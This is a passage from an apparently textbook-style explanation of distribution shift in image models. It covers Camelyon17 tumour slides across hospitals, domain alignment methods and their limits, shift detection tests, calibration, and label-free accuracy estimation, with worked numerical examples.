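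The old test set has its own problems. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* describes accuracy on ImageNet as saturated, and researchers are still revising its labels (*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, 2026). A model can also score well on it and still be sensitive to small changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six foundation models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the edits lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on them.

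## Tumour slides from hospitals not seen in training

Microscope images from different hospitals vary in brightness, compression and colour. To look for cancer, a laboratory cuts tissue into thin slices, dyes them and scans them. The usual dyes are haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. Laboratories stain more or less strongly and use different scanners, so similar tumours can look dark violet in one hospital's images and pale pink in another's.

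*WILDS* (2020) is a set of ten datasets, each with a shift that occurs in practice. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues used its tumour dataset, Camelyon17, to test whether special training methods do better than ordinary training on slides from hospitals that contributed nothing to the training data. Researchers call the goal of doing well in such unseen domains domain generalisation.

### The Camelyon17 task

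The 50 slides, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals, show lymph nodes from patients whose breast cancer may have spread. Pathologists outlined the tumours by hand. Whole slides are too large for an ordinary network, so Koh and colleagues cut them into 455,954 patches of 96 × 96 pixels. The network has to predict whether the central 32 × 32 pixels of a patch contain any tumour.

The training set has 302,436 patches from three hospitals, and another 33,560 patches from the same slides form a validation set. A fourth hospital supplies 34,904 patches for a second validation set, and a fifth supplies the 85,054 test patches. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive. They also made half of each hospital's patches show tumour, which rules out label shift as the cause of any drop in accuracy. Earlier research on similar slides suggests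 that the hospitals differ mainly in staining, though their patients may differ too.

The score for the familiar hospitals is too high even as a measure of performance at those hospitals. Koh and colleagues cut the patches 32 pixels apart, so neighbouring patches share two thirds of their pixels. One neighbour can be in the training set while the other is in the validation set, which is the leakage described in the first section.

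### Accuracy at the fifth hospital

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, the network from the pneumonia study, ten times from scratch. With ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation), its accuracy averaged 93.2% at the familiar hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth and 70.3% at the fifth, where guessing would score 50%. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) repeated the experiment and reported 96.6% at the familiar hospitals, 78.7% at the fourth and 67.3% at the fifth.

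To check whether the fifth hospital's slides were just harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, although the added slide held only about 6% of the hospital's patches. This removed about two fifths of the errors, which suggests that the model's unfamiliarity with the hospital's slides, and not only their difficulty, had lowered its accuracy. They tried only one slide, and a different one might have produced a smaller or larger gain.

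The 23-point drop is larger than is typical between hospitals, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets with large drops in WILDS and then picked the most unusual-looking hospital for the test. Patches from one slide also share their staining, so, like the near-identical frames in the first section, they provide less evidence than the same number of independent patches would. If all the patches from a slide counted as one observation, ten slides would leave a margin of error of 43 points.

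### Runs that differ only in the random seed

The ten networks had the same design, settings and training images. They differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order of the images. Their accuracies at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points, so about two thirds of such networks would score between 64% and 77%.

Those networks had stopped training when their accuracy at the fourth hospital was highest. The contrast was sharper when Koh and colleagues instead used the familiar hospitals to choose the settings and the stopping point. Accuracy was 98.7% at the familiar hospitals (standard deviation 0.1 points) and 65.8% at the fifth (standard deviation 4.9 points). Scores close to 100% have less room to vary, but even on the probit scale from the previous section, the spread at the fifth hospital is roughly four times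 the spread at the familiar ones.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. The equation a + b = 1 is underspecified in the same sense, because it has many solutions and no basis for preferring one.

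Suppose a network scores each patch by a × shape + b × colour and labels it a tumour if the score is positive. At the training hospitals, both cues are +1 for every tumour patch and −1 for every normal one, so any positive weights with a + b = 1 give identical, perfect scores. At a new hospital with darker stain, colour is +1 for every patch, and a normal patch scores b − a. A network with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 still labels every patch correctly, but one with a = 0.4 and b = 0.6 labels every patch a tumour. Which of the two networks the developers get depends on the starting weights, and no validation image from the training hospitals can distinguish them.

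D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut predicts the labels better than the intended feature on the training distribution, as with the accidental cue in the first section. In those cases, every well-trained network should have the same fault. Under underspecification, a network without the fault can do just as well on the validation set, but training may not find it.

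They found the effect in a model for diabetic eye disease, which they trained ten times with different random seeds for the final stage. The AUC varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such photographs, but the difference was still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). They also trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The standard deviation of the copies' accuracies was about 0.1 points on ordinary test images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, the household photographs from the previous section, it was only 0.2 points, but any two copies gave different answers for about half the pictures.

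The effect varies in strength between datasets, and Camelyon17 is an extreme case. Koh and colleagues found an average standard deviation across WILDS of 2.6 points on new domains and 2.0 on familiar ones, leaving out two datasets that measure accuracy on small groups.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Many of the special methods rest on an inequality that Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2007. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, restate it. Without the term for the limited number of images, and with the distance scaled so that it needs no factor of ½, it reads

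new error ≤ training error + D + λ

The training error is the model's error rate on the training distribution. D is a distance between the two domains. Any two classifiers that the network could become disagree on some fraction of the images from each domain, and D is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of the error rates on the two domains for the single classifier that does best on both together.

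The proof uses that best joint classifier, h*. At the new hospital, the network can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most D higher than at the training hospital, where they disagree only when one of them is wrong. The network's error at the new hospital is therefore at most its training error plus D plus λ, the sum of h*'s errors at the two hospitals. With a training error of 2%, a D of 25 points and a λ of 3%, the new error is at most 30%.

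The bound is usually useless on raw images. Zech and colleagues trained a network that identified an X-ray's hospital almost perfectly. Such a network and a classifier that always outputs "training hospital" will almost always give the same output on images from the training hospital and different outputs on images from the new one. D is then close to 1, so the bound allows any error up to 100%.

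The bound also applies to the features inside a network. If the features look alike at both hospitals, D is small, and developers can check this with unlabelled images. Measuring λ requires labels from the new hospital, because λ depends on the correct answers.

### Making the hospitals look alike

Domain-adversarial training reduces D by setting two parts of a network against each other. One part turns a patch into features. A second part predicts tumour from the features, and a third, the domain classifier, predicts which hospital the patch came from. In each round, the program runs a batch of patches from several hospitals through the network and adjusts the second and third parts to do their own tasks better. It then adjusts each parameter θ of the feature part so that the tumour loss falls and the hospital loss rises:

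θ ← θ − η(∂L_tumour/∂θ − μ ∂L_hospital/∂θ)

Here η is the step size and μ is the weight given to hiding the hospital. Suppose that, for one parameter, the tumour loss has a slope of 0.2 and the hospital loss has a slope of 0.5. With μ = 1, the expression in brackets is −0.3, so the parameter rises, although the tumour loss alone would have lowered it. If the domain classifier ends up doing no better than chance, a classifier of that kind can no longer identify the hospital from the features.

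Correlation alignment, or CORAL, does without the contest. For each hospital in a batch, the program calculates the mean m of every feature and the covariance matrix C, which records how much each feature varies and how strongly each pair of features varies together. Apart from scaling factors, it then adds a penalty to the usual loss for every pair of hospitals A and B:

penalty = ‖m_A − m_B‖² + ‖C_A − C_B‖²

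If darker stain gives one feature a mean of 5 at hospital A and 2 at hospital B, that feature alone adds 9 to the penalty. The network can lower the penalty by making the feature depend less on the stain. Two sets of features can have equal means and covariances and still differ in other ways, so CORAL enforces a weaker form of similarity than a perfect domain classifier would.

Both methods can use unlabelled images from the new hospital, a task called domain adaptation. In domain generalisation, researchers align only the training hospitals with one another, hoping that features common to three hospitals will also work for a fifth.

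### When alignment raises the error

These methods reduce the training error and D, but they can increase λ without any sign of it in the training images. Zhao and colleagues show this with a single number x in place of an image. In the training domain, x is spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 if x is above −½. In the new domain, x is spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 if x is below 1½. A classifier that outputs 1 when x is between −½ and 1½, and 0 otherwise, makes no mistakes in either domain, so λ is 0.

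The network can now align the two domains by adding 1 to negative numbers and subtracting 1 from positive ones. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so D is 0. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the training domain and to the lower half in the new one. Any answer a classifier gives for a value is right in one domain and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100%. λ has risen from 0 to 1, and a network with no training error gets everything wrong in the new domain. On slides, the equivalent would be features that match one hospital's tumours with another hospital's healthy tissue.

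That example is contrived, but alignment must also fail whenever the classes differ in frequency. If the features have the same distribution at two hospitals, the network labels the same share of patches as tumour at both. If half the patches show tumour at one hospital and a tenth at the other, its error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 40 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect alignment. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) therefore calls alignment methods fundamentally flawed when class frequencies differ.

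Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of digits with different class frequencies, using labelled images from one and unlabelled images from another. Accuracy on the new collection rose within the first ten iterations and then declined slowly, while accuracy on the training collection kept improving. A developer without labels from the new collection could not have known when to stop training.

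The original Camelyon17 collection includes 950 slides without tumour outlines, which can serve as unlabelled data. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) examines the same question on Camelyon17 and seven other datasets, comparing ordinary training with alignment methods that can use unlabelled images. With unlabelled images from the new hospital, a method can reduce D for that hospital, but it still cannot measure λ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) similarly concludes that success often depends on assumptions about quantities nobody can observe.

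### Special methods against ordinary training

Koh and colleagues tested CORAL, invariant risk minimisation and group DRO on Camelyon17, with hospitals as the environments or groups. None of the three received any images from the fifth hospital. The accuracies are averages over ten runs, in percent, with the standard deviation at the fifth hospital in brackets:

| Method | Familiar hospitals | Fourth hospital | Fifth hospital |
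|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.2 | 84.9 | 70.3 (6.4) |
| CORAL | 95.4 | 86.2 | 59.5 (7.7) |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 91.6 | 86.2 | 64.2 (8.1) |
| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 (7.3) |

The difference between ordinary training and group DRO is well within the noise of ten runs. CORAL's 11-point drop is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. One possible explanation is that the features common to three similar hospitals still included some that changed at the fifth, but the experiment did not test this. Unequal class frequencies cannot have caused the drop, because half of each hospital's patches are tumour.

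Ordinary training also did best on most of the other WILDS datasets. The clear exception was a collection of online comments, where the task was to do well on groups already present in the training data. On camera-trap pictures, CORAL beat ordinary training by only 1.8 points on a 100-point scale.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had found much the same with other pictures. It compared ordinary training with eight special methods, including domain-adversarial training and CORAL, on seven collections, including the camera-trap pictures from *Recognition in Terra Incognita*. Each time, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held one domain back for testing and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. Under these equal conditions, ordinary training performed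 as well as the best special methods.

It also beat the best published results they knew of on four standard collections. On one collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, it averaged 85.7%, compared with the earlier record of 84.5%. These comparisons are less fair, because most earlier studies had used a smaller network. They still suggest that some of the progress credited to special methods could have come from a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning.

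These results, like the Waterbirds scores, show that a new method needs to be compared with well-tuned ordinary training. They don't rule out that a special method could work, because WILDS and Gulrajani's study tested methods from 2020 and earlier, some of them made for other tasks. Koh and colleagues point out, for example, that CORAL was designed for cases where unlabelled images from the new domain are available.

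### Choosing a model without the new hospital

Special methods have additional settings, such as the weight μ, whose best values depend on the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguish three ways of choosing these values. Developers can use validation images from the training domains, which assumes that the new domain resembles them. They can leave out one training domain at a time, test on it and average the scores, which assumes that the new domain differs from the training domains about as much as they differ from each other. Or they can use labelled images from the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid test, because a method could simply train on those images. They conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete.

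When Koh and colleagues used ordinary training on Camelyon17 and selected models by their accuracy on images from the fourth hospital, accuracy at the fifth was 70.3%, compared with 65.8% when they selected by images from the training hospitals. Accuracy varied so much between runs that the gain is suggestive but not certain. In experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, selecting by validation images from the training domains worked better. Koh and colleagues suspect that this is because those experiments used only a few domains that were very different from one another, such as cartoons and photographs.

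Even results from a separate hospital can be misleading. All three special methods scored slightly higher than ordinary training at the fourth hospital and lower at the fifth, so a developer who relied on the fourth would have picked CORAL or invariant risk minimisation, the two worst choices. For both of these methods, the search had also selected the weakest penalty in its range. The one labelled slide from the fifth hospital raised accuracy by 12 points, far more than any of the methods did.

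### Varying the stain

If staining causes most of the drop, a developer can use stain normalisation, which adjusts every slide to a common set of colours. Another option is stain augmentation, which randomly varies the colours of the training slides so that colour becomes an unreliable cue. A common version of augmentation estimates how much of each dye a pixel contains, multiplies each amount by a random factor and converts the result back to colour. If a dye lets half the light through, 1.2 times as much of it lets through 0.5^1.2, or about 44%.

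Koh and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Tellez and colleagues in which specialised stain augmentation closed the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals on a variant of this dataset made from the same slides. The technique did far better than any of the general methods and required no data from the new hospitals, but somebody had to know that staining was the problem. The WILDS leaderboard therefore ranks methods with colour-specific techniques separately from general ones. *Learning domain-agnostic visual representation for computational pathology using medically-irrelevant style transfer augmentation* (2021) proposes varying more than the stain by giving the training patches the style of non-medical pictures.

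Augmentation cannot protect against differences it does not imitate. For example, patients at one hospital may be older or have a rarer subtype of cancer, and changing a slide's colours does not turn one subtype into another.

### Foundation models for pathology

Developers have since built foundation models for pathology by pretraining on large collections of slides. De Jong and colleagues tested ten public models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) and found that the features of all ten still carried strong information about the medical centre. For nine of them, a classifier could identify the centre from the features with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025). Slides from many laboratories might have been expected to teach a network to ignore the stain, because varied training pictures had made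 CLIP more robust on photographs.

Their robustness index is based on the 50 images whose features are closest to those of each image. It compares how many of the 50 share the image's cancer type with how many share its medical centre. If 30 share the type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, and only marginally.

A model can encode which hospital a slide came from without harm, as long as the classifier built on it ignores that information. In de Jong's tests the classifiers used it, and they made systematic mistakes because of images of other cancer types from the same centre. If a patient's cancer is rare at that hospital, the slide's closest matches may be slides from the same laboratory that show a more common cancer, and a classifier that relies on the closest matches will then give the more common diagnosis. The hospital became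 a predictor of pneumonia in X-rays in the same way.

Kömen and colleagues had reached a similar result in *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* (2024). The distances between patches depended mainly on information about the hospital, and this information could lower a classifier's accuracy when the classes were unevenly distributed across hospitals. They used small datasets in which they already knew the hospitals differed greatly, and they did not test the classifier on hospitals missing from its training data.

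A later analysis by Kömen and colleagues, which *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also summarises, covered 20 models. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. These scores do not seem to be on the same scale as de Jong's, on which Virchow2 exceeded 1. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69), so larger collections may help, although such models can also differ in design. Combining stain normalisation with a correction of the features reduced the problem but did not remove the drop in accuracy between centres, so staining is probably not the only difference these models pick up.

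*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) trains ten such models further to make them less sensitive to the medical centre a slide comes from. It measures the result with PathoROB, a benchmark of 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres. A higher score is evidence that the models' features depend less on the hospital, but it does not guarantee better diagnoses at a new one. As in the example by Zhao and colleagues, training that removes information about the hospital may also discard or distort information about the disease, and checking for this requires labelled slides from the new hospital.

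## Detecting a shift before labels arrive

Pathologists need time to label slides, so when a model moves to a new hospital, its developer starts with unlabeled images. The developer can still check whether these differ from the training images. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) introduced the idea as a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 pictures from each of 12 popular collections and trained a simple classifier to identify the collection a picture came from. It was right on 39% of held-out pictures, compared with 8% for guessing. Some collections contained mostly street scenes and others mostly single objects, which made the game easier. But the classifier also scored 61% on cropped pictures of cars from five collections, where guessing would score 20%. One collection had mostly side views of cars, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

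### The same game with modern networks

Researchers then spent a decade building larger and more varied collections, which should have made it harder to tell which collection a picture came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, tested three collections meant for pretraining. YFCC comes from Flickr, CC from captioned pictures across the web, and DataComp from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After training on a million pictures from each, a convolutional network identified the collection for 84.7% of held-out pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

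As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as three collections. A network could memorise which sample each picture came from if there were few enough pictures, but it did no better than guessing on held-out pictures. A high held-out score therefore requires a real difference between the collections.

Researchers disagree about what that difference is. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise and shrank them to as little as 32 × 32 pixels, and accuracy never fell below 68%. They concluded that the network was using more than traces of file compression. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that these changes leave another trace intact. The collections store pictures at different sizes, and shrinking a large picture to the network's input size leaves a different fine pattern from enlarging a small one. When they gave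 three trained networks meaningless textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. To blur these differences, they also shrank every picture to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged it again, and accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

The textures are good evidence that networks use the traces of resizing. The drop to 70% is harder to interpret because shrinking also destroys real detail. Liu and He had lost only six points after shrinking pictures further, to 64 × 64 pixels, but they used a hundred times as many training pictures.

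Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the pictures into three clusters by content, using features from the foundation model DINOv2 and no information about which collection each picture came from. The clusters matched the collections for only 47% of the pictures. They conclude that the content hardly differs, but this is a stronger claim than the result supports. Clustering finds the largest differences among pictures, such as animals against buildings, and two collections can contain different proportions of animals and buildings without forming separate clusters. A linear classifier trained on the same features identified the correct collection for 67% of the pictures.

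### Turning the game into a test

A developer can check for a shift by training a classifier to tell the validation images from the images that have arrived since release. The developer mixes equal numbers of both, trains the classifier on half of the mixture, and tests it on the other half. Nobody has to label the images as old or new by hand, because the developer knows when each one arrived. If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected accuracy is 50%, however good the classifier is.

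Suppose it is right on 560 of 1,000 held-out images. Chance alone would give 500 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8, so

z = (560 − 500) / 15.8 = 3.8

If nothing had changed, a result this far from 500 in either direction would occur less than once in 5,000 tests. Provided the images are independent, the developer can conclude that the new images differ from the old ones.

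z depends on the number of images as well as the size of the difference. With 56% correct on 100 images, z is only 1.2, which is unremarkable. With 51% correct on 100,000 images, it is 6.3. A busy hospital can therefore detect changes too small to matter, and a small clinic may miss a large one.

A z of 3.8 doesn't show that the model is doing worse. The classifier may have detected a new compression setting that doesn't affect the diagnosis. In Torralba and Efros's experiments, a classifier trained on ImageNet to recognize people did better on other collections, averaging 33.9 out of 100 on five of them compared with 20.7 on ImageNet's own test pictures. Two of those five collections were easier. A z near zero doesn't show that the model is safe either, because concept shift can leave the images unchanged.

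### Testing the model's own outputs

Training a classifier is only one way to compare two sets of images. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested several methods on two collections of small images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. They altered the test images in known ways and counted how often each method detected a shift. They added random noise, used adversarial examples, or rotated, moved or enlarged the images. In other tests they removed some or all images of one class, which is a label shift. The changes affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images.

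Most of the methods first reduce each image to a short list of numbers and then run a statistical test on those numbers. One option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a single number between the two sets:

Z = max over v of |F_old(v) − F_new(v)|

F(v) is the share of images for which the number is at most v, and Z is the largest difference between F(v) for the old images and F(v) for the new ones. If the network gives "cat" a probability of at most 0.1 for 30% of the old images and 45% of the new ones, Z is at least 0.15. Ten class probabilities require ten such tests, so the threshold for an alarm drops from p = 0.05 to p = 0.005 to keep the overall false alarm rate at or below 5%. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead tests all the numbers together. It checks whether images resemble others in their own set more than they resemble images in the other set.

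These are the percentages of shifts that some of the methods detected, by the number of new images:

| What the method compares | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's class probabilities | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| The network's predicted labels only | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Raw pixels, one at a time | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| Features from an untrained network, with MMD | 20 | 43 | 61 | not run |
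| A classifier trained to separate old from new | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The average detection rates combine very different results for large and small shifts. Using the class probabilities, the researchers detected 82% of the large shifts from 100 images, but only 14% of the small ones. With 10,000 images, they still detected only 54% of the small shifts.

The classifier from the worked example did badly with few images, probably because half of them go into training it. The best method used the outputs of the network that was already classifying the images. For label shift, this works because a change in class frequencies changes how often the network flags an image, unless it flags both classes equally often. For example, a network that flags 90% of malignant moles and 20% of benign ones flags 55% of all moles when half are malignant and 27% when a tenth are.

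This argument does not cover noise or rotation, and Rabanser and colleagues were surprised that the method did well there too. This may be partly because it tests so few numbers. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a pixel-by-pixel test must lower its threshold to p = 0.00006, while a test of ten probabilities only has to lower it to 0.005. The probabilities also change when the classifier becomes slightly less confident but predicts the same label, which would explain why they worked better than labels alone.

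Some of the shifts that the tests detected were real but did not reduce accuracy. In one experiment, the old images showed 100 objects from angles between 0° and 175°, and the new ones showed the same objects from the other side. The tests detected the difference, but the network was as accurate as before. The tests even detected a shift between MNIST's original training and test sets, which researchers had generally treated as a random split. One difference is that the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set.

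Rabanser and colleagues propose checking whether a shift does harm by labelling a few of the new images. The classifier that separates old images from new picks the ones it most confidently calls new, an expert labels them, and the developer checks the network's answers against those labels. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the images. The selected images are the least typical of the new ones, so accuracy on them could be well below accuracy on the rest, particularly if only a tenth of the images have changed.

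### Chest X-rays before and during COVID-19

Hospitals call a shift over time "data drift", and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic was an extreme case. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) examined 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a group of hospitals in Mississauga, Canada, from 2016 to 2020. A neural network was used to check each image for 14 findings. In March 2020, cloudy patches in both lungs, rare until then, became common, and patients with other illnesses stayed away.

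The researchers repeatedly compared 500 X-rays from one period with 500 from a later one. Their most sensitive method applied MMD to a combination of image features and the network's outputs. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, each after a delay. The network's AUC, averaged over the 14 findings, hardly changed.

Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking performance is a poor way to detect drift. This is true, but the AUC may also have been stable because the network still recognised the 14 findings as well as before, as COVID-19 was not one of them. The AUC is also unaffected by changes in how common a disease is. Scores for individual findings moved more than the averages did, but they were also noisier.

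A program extracted the labels behind that AUC from the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can make such labels inaccurate too. Manual checks can miss a change in the mix of patients if the mix in the sample stays fixed. Suppose a hospital checks 90 men and 10 women every month, and the network's error rate is 8% for men and 20% for women, so the measured error is 9.2%. If the hospital's patients change from 90% men to 90% women, the true error rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%. A drift alarm would warn the hospital that its sample no longer represents its patients.

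The researchers also created artificial drifts by replacing part of a sample of 4,000 X-rays with patients from one group. Replacing 5% of the sample with patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but it took 30% for patients over 65. The gap is smaller than it looks because young adults were only 6% of all patients, so adding 5% nearly doubles their share, to 10.7%. People over 65 were already 62%, and adding 30% raises their share only to 73%. Rarity can't fully explain the results, since the method detected additional inpatients (57% of patients) more easily than additional outpatients (19%). Kore and colleagues could not explain the pattern, and they worry that such monitoring protects some groups of patients better than others.

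Sample size was the main practical limit. In tests that increased the share of men, samples of 500 X-rays never gave a p-value below 0.1, while samples of 4,000 gave one below 0.05 once the increase reached 40%. The whole hospital group averaged about 4,000 usable X-rays a month, but a clinic that takes ten a day would need more than a year to collect that many.

### Whether one image is unfamiliar

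A developer needs a score for each image and a threshold beyond which the system passes the image to a person, because a test on thousands of images can't flag an individual patient's X-ray.

The simplest such score, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed, is the network's confidence, meaning its highest class probability. A low value suggests an unfamiliar image. But a cat-and-dog classifier computes that probability only from how far apart its raw scores for the two classes are:

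P(cat) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where a is the score for "cat" and b the score for "dog". A fox with pointed ears might get a = 5 and b = 1, which gives 98% for "cat". A blurred photograph of a real cat might get 1 and 0, which gives 73%. A threshold of 90% would reject the cat and accept the fox. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so the network has no way to output "neither".

A distance score avoids this by checking how far the image's features are from those of the training images. One version measures each feature φ_j in standard deviations s_j from its training mean m_j:

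d(x)² = Σ ((φ_j(x) − m_j) / s_j)²

With 100 features, an ordinary training image has a d of about 10, because each feature is typically about one standard deviation from its mean. A fox image that differs only in having one feature three standard deviations from its mean has a d of 10.4, which is hard to distinguish from 10. The features may also omit whatever distinguishes a fox, because the model didn't need it to separate cats from dogs. On tissue slides, by contrast, a harmless change of stain can make every image look unfamiliar.

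Even with a good score, most alarms can be false if unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose the threshold catches 80% of foxes and wrongly flags 5% of cats and dogs. Among 1,000 pictures with ten foxes, it flags eight foxes and about 50 cats and dogs, so only about one alarm in seven is correct.

Some errors also occur on familiar images. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish several situations. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions for which engineers designed a European car. A rare European sign is within those conditions, but the training set may contain too few examples. The network may also have failed to learn a sign that the training data covered, and a novelty score can't be expected to flag that sign. It would also miss a pure label shift, because each mole at the screening clinic looks like moles from the training set.

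### Confidence and calibration under shift

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives 90% confidence. The usual measure of the mismatch, expected calibration error, sorts the images into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_g / n) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of images in group g and n is the total. If half the images have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, and the other half have 70% and 60%, the error is 7.5 points.

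Developers can often fix poor calibration with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a number T chosen on the validation set. For example, raw scores of 4 and 0 for two classes give 98% confidence in the first class, and setting T = 2 lowers that to 88%. Temperature scaling never changes the predicted label. But a T chosen for the training distribution may leave the model poorly calibrated on a new one.

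Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested this and other methods in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, using images that they rotated, moved or corrupted by increasing amounts. Accuracy and calibration generally got worse as the changes grew. Temperature scaling worked well on unaltered images but poorly on heavily altered ones, so good calibration on a validation set did not predict good calibration under shift. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks worked best overall, though it did not prevent the decline. If the reported figures are right, the US Air Force's missile program was much more overconfident, with 90% confidence and 25% accuracy.

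A shift can make calibration better or worse. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by changing the contrast or covering the centre, and ran two networks on each version. Calibration error rose in 38 of the 60 cases and fell in 22. An overconfident network can become better calibrated by accident if a change lowers its confidence more than its accuracy.

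### Estimating accuracy without labels

If a network stayed calibrated on new images, its average confidence would equal its accuracy, so developers could measure accuracy without labels. Calibration often fails under shift, so *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses a different measure, average thresholded confidence. The developer chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of validation images above it equals the validation accuracy. If the network labels 920 of 1,000 validation images correctly, the threshold is the confidence that 920 of the 1,000 exceed, say 0.7. If 760 of 1,000 new images exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy on new images is 76%.

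The method works only if the relation between accuracy and the share of images above the threshold stays the same. The confidence values don't have to be correct probabilities, because a network whose confidence is always too high gets a higher threshold, which compensates. Garg and colleagues tested the method on artificial corruptions, re-collected test sets and new subgroups within known classes, and report estimates two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. It would fail where a network's confidence stays high when it is wrong, as the missile program's reportedly did.

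Another method trains networks from different random seeds, so that they make partly different mistakes, and measures how often two of them give the same label. This doesn't require knowing the correct label. When many networks are plotted by their accuracy on old and new images, the points often fall near a straight line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports that where this line exists, the agreement between pairs of networks follows almost the same line. A developer can therefore draw the line without labels for the new images and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on them from its accuracy on the old ones.

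Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84.1% of the old images and 69.1% of the new ones, and a second pair on 97.7% and 90.3%. On the probit scale from the ImageNet section, these are 1 and 0.5 for the first pair, and 2 and 1.3 for the second, which gives the line

new = 0.8 × old − 0.3

A network with 93.3% accuracy on the old images is at 1.5 on this scale. The line gives 0.9 for the new images, which is an accuracy of about 82%.

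The method is unreliable when the networks' accuracies don't follow a line, as with the tumour slides. Baek and colleagues found that in such cases agreement usually doesn't follow a line either, which gives a developer some warning. The warning could fail if all the networks learned the same shortcut, because they would then agree on wrong answers for the new images.

### Why every estimate needs an assumption

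No method that uses only the images can avoid these failures altogether. In the first section's example, swapping the cat and dog labels leaves the images unchanged, so such a method must give the same accuracy estimate before and after the swap. If the network is right on every image before the swap, it is wrong on every image afterward, so the estimate must be off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the two cases.

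Ruling out a complete swap of labels requires an assumption about the shift, even though such a swap seems absurd. Assuming covariate shift rules it out only for kinds of image that were in the training set. For a new kind, the old data don't determine the correct label. Average thresholded confidence instead assumes that the share of images above a confidence threshold will still match accuracy, and the agreement method assumes that accuracy follows the same linear trend as agreement between models. A developer can check either assumption on earlier shifts that have labels, but has to trust that the next shift will resemble them.

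### Measuring the size and harm of a shift

Badea and colleagues built a case in which a shift is certain to be harmless, to see which alarms would go off anyway. The last layer of a network computes its scores from a list of features h as

z = Wh + b

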